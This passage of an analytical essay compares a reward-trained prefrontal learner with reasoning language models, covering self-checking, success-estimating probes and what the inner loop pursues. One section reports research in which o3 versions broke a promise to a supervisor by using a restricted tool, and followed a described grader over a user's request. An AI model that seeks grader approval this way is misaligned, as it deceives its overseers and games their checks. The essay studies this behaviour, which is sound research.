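The simulated network starts untrained, so reward must have produced its inner loop. A reasoning model's reinforcement training starts with a network that has already learned from human text to reflect, at least occasionally. Zhu and colleagues found that a base model's internal activity just before reflection differed from its activity at similar moments without reflection, about as clearly as in a model trained to reason. The case that reward created the inner loop is therefore much stronger for the simulation than for reasoning models.

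Real animals don't start as blank networks either. In Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' alternative model, a prefrontal network learns to predict observations and a separate network learns from reward. This may be a better match for a reasoning model, because pretraining on next tokens is also learning by prediction. The match is imperfect, though, because reinforcement changes the same weights that pretraining did, while their model keeps the two kinds of learning in separate networks.

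The range of tasks determines what an inner loop can specialize in. Lever tasks differ only in how often each lever gives a reward, so a network can learn a procedure that fits that structure exactly. Problems in algebra and programming have much less in common, so a procedure that helps with all of them has to be general, such as trying something and checking whether it works. The work on reward-seeking suggests that working out what the grader rewards is another general procedure.

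### Self-checking in place of reward

The largest difference is that the simulated prefrontal network receives reward as an input on every trial, while a model reasoning alone has only its own checks.

The two-lever game shows how an inaccurate checker can do harm. Suppose the player can't see the payouts, but a checker reports after each pull whether it paid. The player stays if the checker reports success and switches if it reports failure. With an accurate checker, the player loses an average of 0.5 over ten pulls, as before. Without any reports, the player can only guess and loses 5 on average. If the checker gets the two levers backwards, a player who starts on the bad lever stays there, and one who starts on the good lever switches to the bad one after a single pull, so the average loss is 9.5.

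A checker that is backwards in one task out of five and accurate in the others is still useful, because the average loss is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 9.5 = 2.3. But in the tasks where it is backwards, the player does worse than by guessing and can't detect the problem from within the task. A faulty check can therefore make an inner loop confidently wrong, whereas missing reward information leaves it uncertain.

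A reasoning model may not gain anything by checking its answer again. For a learner choosing between a lever that pays 60% of the time and one that pays 40%, each pull gives new evidence, and chance errors average out. A model's repeated checks all come from the same weights and much the same text, so they may repeat the same mistake. Suppose an answer has an even chance of being right, and the model's check passes 95% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. An answer that passes once has a 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.25) = 79% probability of being right, which would rise to 98% if it passed three independent checks. If the later checks only repeat the first calculation, including any mistake in it, the probability stays at 79%.

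The outer loop can partly correct for this because it uses the true score. If the model often approves wrong answers to a certain kind of problem, training makes it less likely to stop at those answers. But this adjusts how much the model relies on its checks only for problems like those in training. On unfamiliar problems, its checks may be less reliable, and no reward arrives to reveal their errors. The lever network, by contrast, still receives payouts when the odds are unfamiliar. An inner loop based on self-checking would therefore probably lose more performance when the task changes, though the lever experiments did not test this.

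Unlike a reward, a check can locate the mistake. A score of 0 for 398 indicates only that the answer is wrong, but recalculating 17 × 4 shows which step to repair. In tasks where answers are much easier to check than to find, such as Countdown, a model's check can be almost as reliable as the grader's verdict and more informative.

Feedback from tools and tests makes the two cases more alike. The test results in RLEF, for instance, come from running the program, so the model's misconceptions don't distort them. But they aren't the reward itself, because a program can pass the public tests and fail the hidden ones.

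Giving a language model the actual reward does not automatically make it good at lever tasks. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) notes that earlier studies of pretrained models in such tasks often needed artificial interventions, and that the models still performed worse than standard algorithms. An inner loop needs both access to reward and training in how to use it.

The brain comparison may work better if a whole chain of thought corresponds to the deliberation before a single choice, rather than to a series of rewarded trials. A person calculating 17 × 24 mentally, for example, gets no reward between steps and learns whether the answer is right only after giving it. Under this comparison, the two-step and lever tasks are a poor match for a reasoning model working alone, but a reasonable one for an agent that acts, sees what happens and acts again.

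### A running estimate of success

If checking takes the place of reward, a model should have some estimate of how well its current attempt is going. Researchers look for this estimate with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a fact from a model's internal activity.

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) divided chains of thought into segments at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check". A second language model found the intermediate answer in each segment and labelled it right or wrong. The researchers then trained a probe to predict that label from the reasoning model's activity at the end of the segment.

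The usual score for such a probe is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC exceeded 0.9 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME problems. In a smaller model, the probe was 79% accurate at its best. It was already about 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a stretch, before the model had written the answer.

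The probes did not always transfer to other subjects. One trained on GSM8K scored 0.80 on MATH but only 0.56 on a set of logic problems, so it had not found a general signal of correctness. The correctness signal was also much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had not learned long reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long reasoning strengthened it. Most of their reasoning models had learned by imitation, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement training strengthened the signal.

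The models also did not make full use of the information available inside them, because they did not reliably stop reasoning when they should have. When an outside program stopped the reasoning once the probe's confidence score was high enough, the model used up to 24% fewer tokens without losing accuracy.

Xu and colleagues looked for something closer to the value estimate in the prefrontal theory. They trained a probe to predict the final reward, and it still worked when they kept fewer than 1% of its inputs, which they call value neurons. Setting the top 1% of these neurons to zero in a single early layer of a 7-billion-weight model lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Removing the same number of random units had almost no effect. The researchers also tested factual recall for one of the layers, and it changed by less than four points.

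Xu and colleagues call this result preliminary. The value neurons may overlap with units that have unusually large activity, and removing those units could damage reasoning for reasons unrelated to reward. The probe also makes predictions before the model has written anything, so it must be partly detecting the difficulty of the question. An estimate of difficulty would not have to change as the reasoning goes well or badly.

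The researchers' work on the model's "dopamine neurons" addresses this problem more directly. They had the model finish a solution many times from the end of each paragraph to estimate the chance of success at that point. They trained another probe to predict how much this chance changed from one paragraph to the next, using only paragraphs where it changed by more than 0.3. In their printed examples, a unit's activity peaks at a key step and dips at a logical mistake.

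Despite the name, these units can't train the model the way dopamine trains the prefrontal network in the 2018 theory, because the model's weights stay fixed while it reasons. They are closer to dopamine's suggested second role of carrying information about rewards, a role that the two-step experiments on mice did not support.

Xu and colleagues also found value neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model in which Zhang and colleagues found a weaker signal. The two results are compatible because one concerns predictions made from the question and the other concerns predictions made from the finished answer. But since an estimate of success can exist without long-reasoning training, it is poor evidence that reinforcement training built an inner learner.

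### What the inner loop pursues

The simulated prefrontal network bases its choices on the reward information it receives as input, even when that information is false. A reasoning model has no such input. Its training could have taught it to aim for any of several targets, including the correct answer, any answer that passes its own checks, and the answer it expects the grader to accept.

On most mathematics problems, the correct answer is also the one the grader approves. But suppose the answer key for 17 × 24 wrongly lists 398, and the model can detect this. A model that aims at correctness would still write 408, while one that aims at the grader's approval would write 398.

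Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created conflicts of this kind in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement training, before any safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents that reversed these preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it could not finish the task without that tool.

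A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In programming tasks, the later versions also followed the grader's preferences more often on neutral style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little, so a growing readiness to follow any instruction in the documents doesn't fully explain the trend.

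The results show that these models' behavior depended on what they had learned about the grader, but not that approval was a goal in itself. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether approval is its final goal or a means of protecting another goal. A fixed habit of doing what graders approve of could also produce much of the effect, without any search for reward within the chain of thought.

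The chains give some evidence of such a search. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 versions reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of responses. One model, asked for an odd number, disregarded the request after noticing stray text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The researchers chose that example for its clarity. They also cite Anthropic's report that weakening Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward in training, which suggests the representation was helping it earn reward.

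The finding may not hold for all reinforcement training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on OLMo 3 before and after reinforcement training and did not find the effect.

Recent mathematical work helps to explain why a tendency to consider the grader might spread. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each batch of GRPO training strengthens a behavior by

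$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar{A},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of answers that show the behavior, $\bar{A}$ is the average advantage of those answers, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training recipe. Suppose a trick useful in only one kind of task appears in 10% of the answers there, and considering the grader appears in 2% of answers to every kind of task. Both have an average advantage of 0.5. If training uses only the first kind of task, the trick gains 0.05 per batch, leaving out the constant, and considering the grader gains 0.01. If that task becomes one of ten equally common kinds, the trick gains only 0.005 on average, while considering the grader still gains 0.01.

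Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) proposes a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. A simpler mathematical model in *Physics of RL* supports this hypothesis. If so, the wide range of tasks that encourages a general inner loop would also encourage that loop to pursue approval.

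But the equations apply to any trait, including a harmless turn of phrase. They can forecast how common a behavior will become, but not whether the model treats it as an objective. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible. These motives could produce much the same behavior in training but different behavior elsewhere.

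### Experiments that could test the comparison

A useful experiment would apply the same kind of probe to a model at many points during reinforcement training. If training builds an inner learner, the model's estimate of success should increasingly follow the quality of its work so far, beyond what the question alone predicts. Soubki and colleagues have used the Price equation to track traits defined by internal activity, so their method could show whether reward favors answers with a more accurate estimate.

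A second experiment would slightly change the model's estimate of success instead of removing it. Raising the estimate should make the model stop sooner, and lowering it should make the model recheck its work or change its approach. Neither change should impair its arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues' intervention changed how much a model reflects, but they did not show that it worked by changing this estimate.

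The most direct test of whether self-checking can substitute for reward would be to repeat the lever experiment in which the network lost its reward input. Researchers could train two copies of a model on problems that allow several attempts, with only one copy receiving a verdict after each attempt, and then give both unfamiliar problems on which self-checks are known to fail. If the comparison with the prefrontal learner is sound, the copy that receives correct verdicts should keep adapting, while the other should persist in its mistakes. False verdicts should mislead the first copy, much as altered reward signals shifted the simulated network's preferences.
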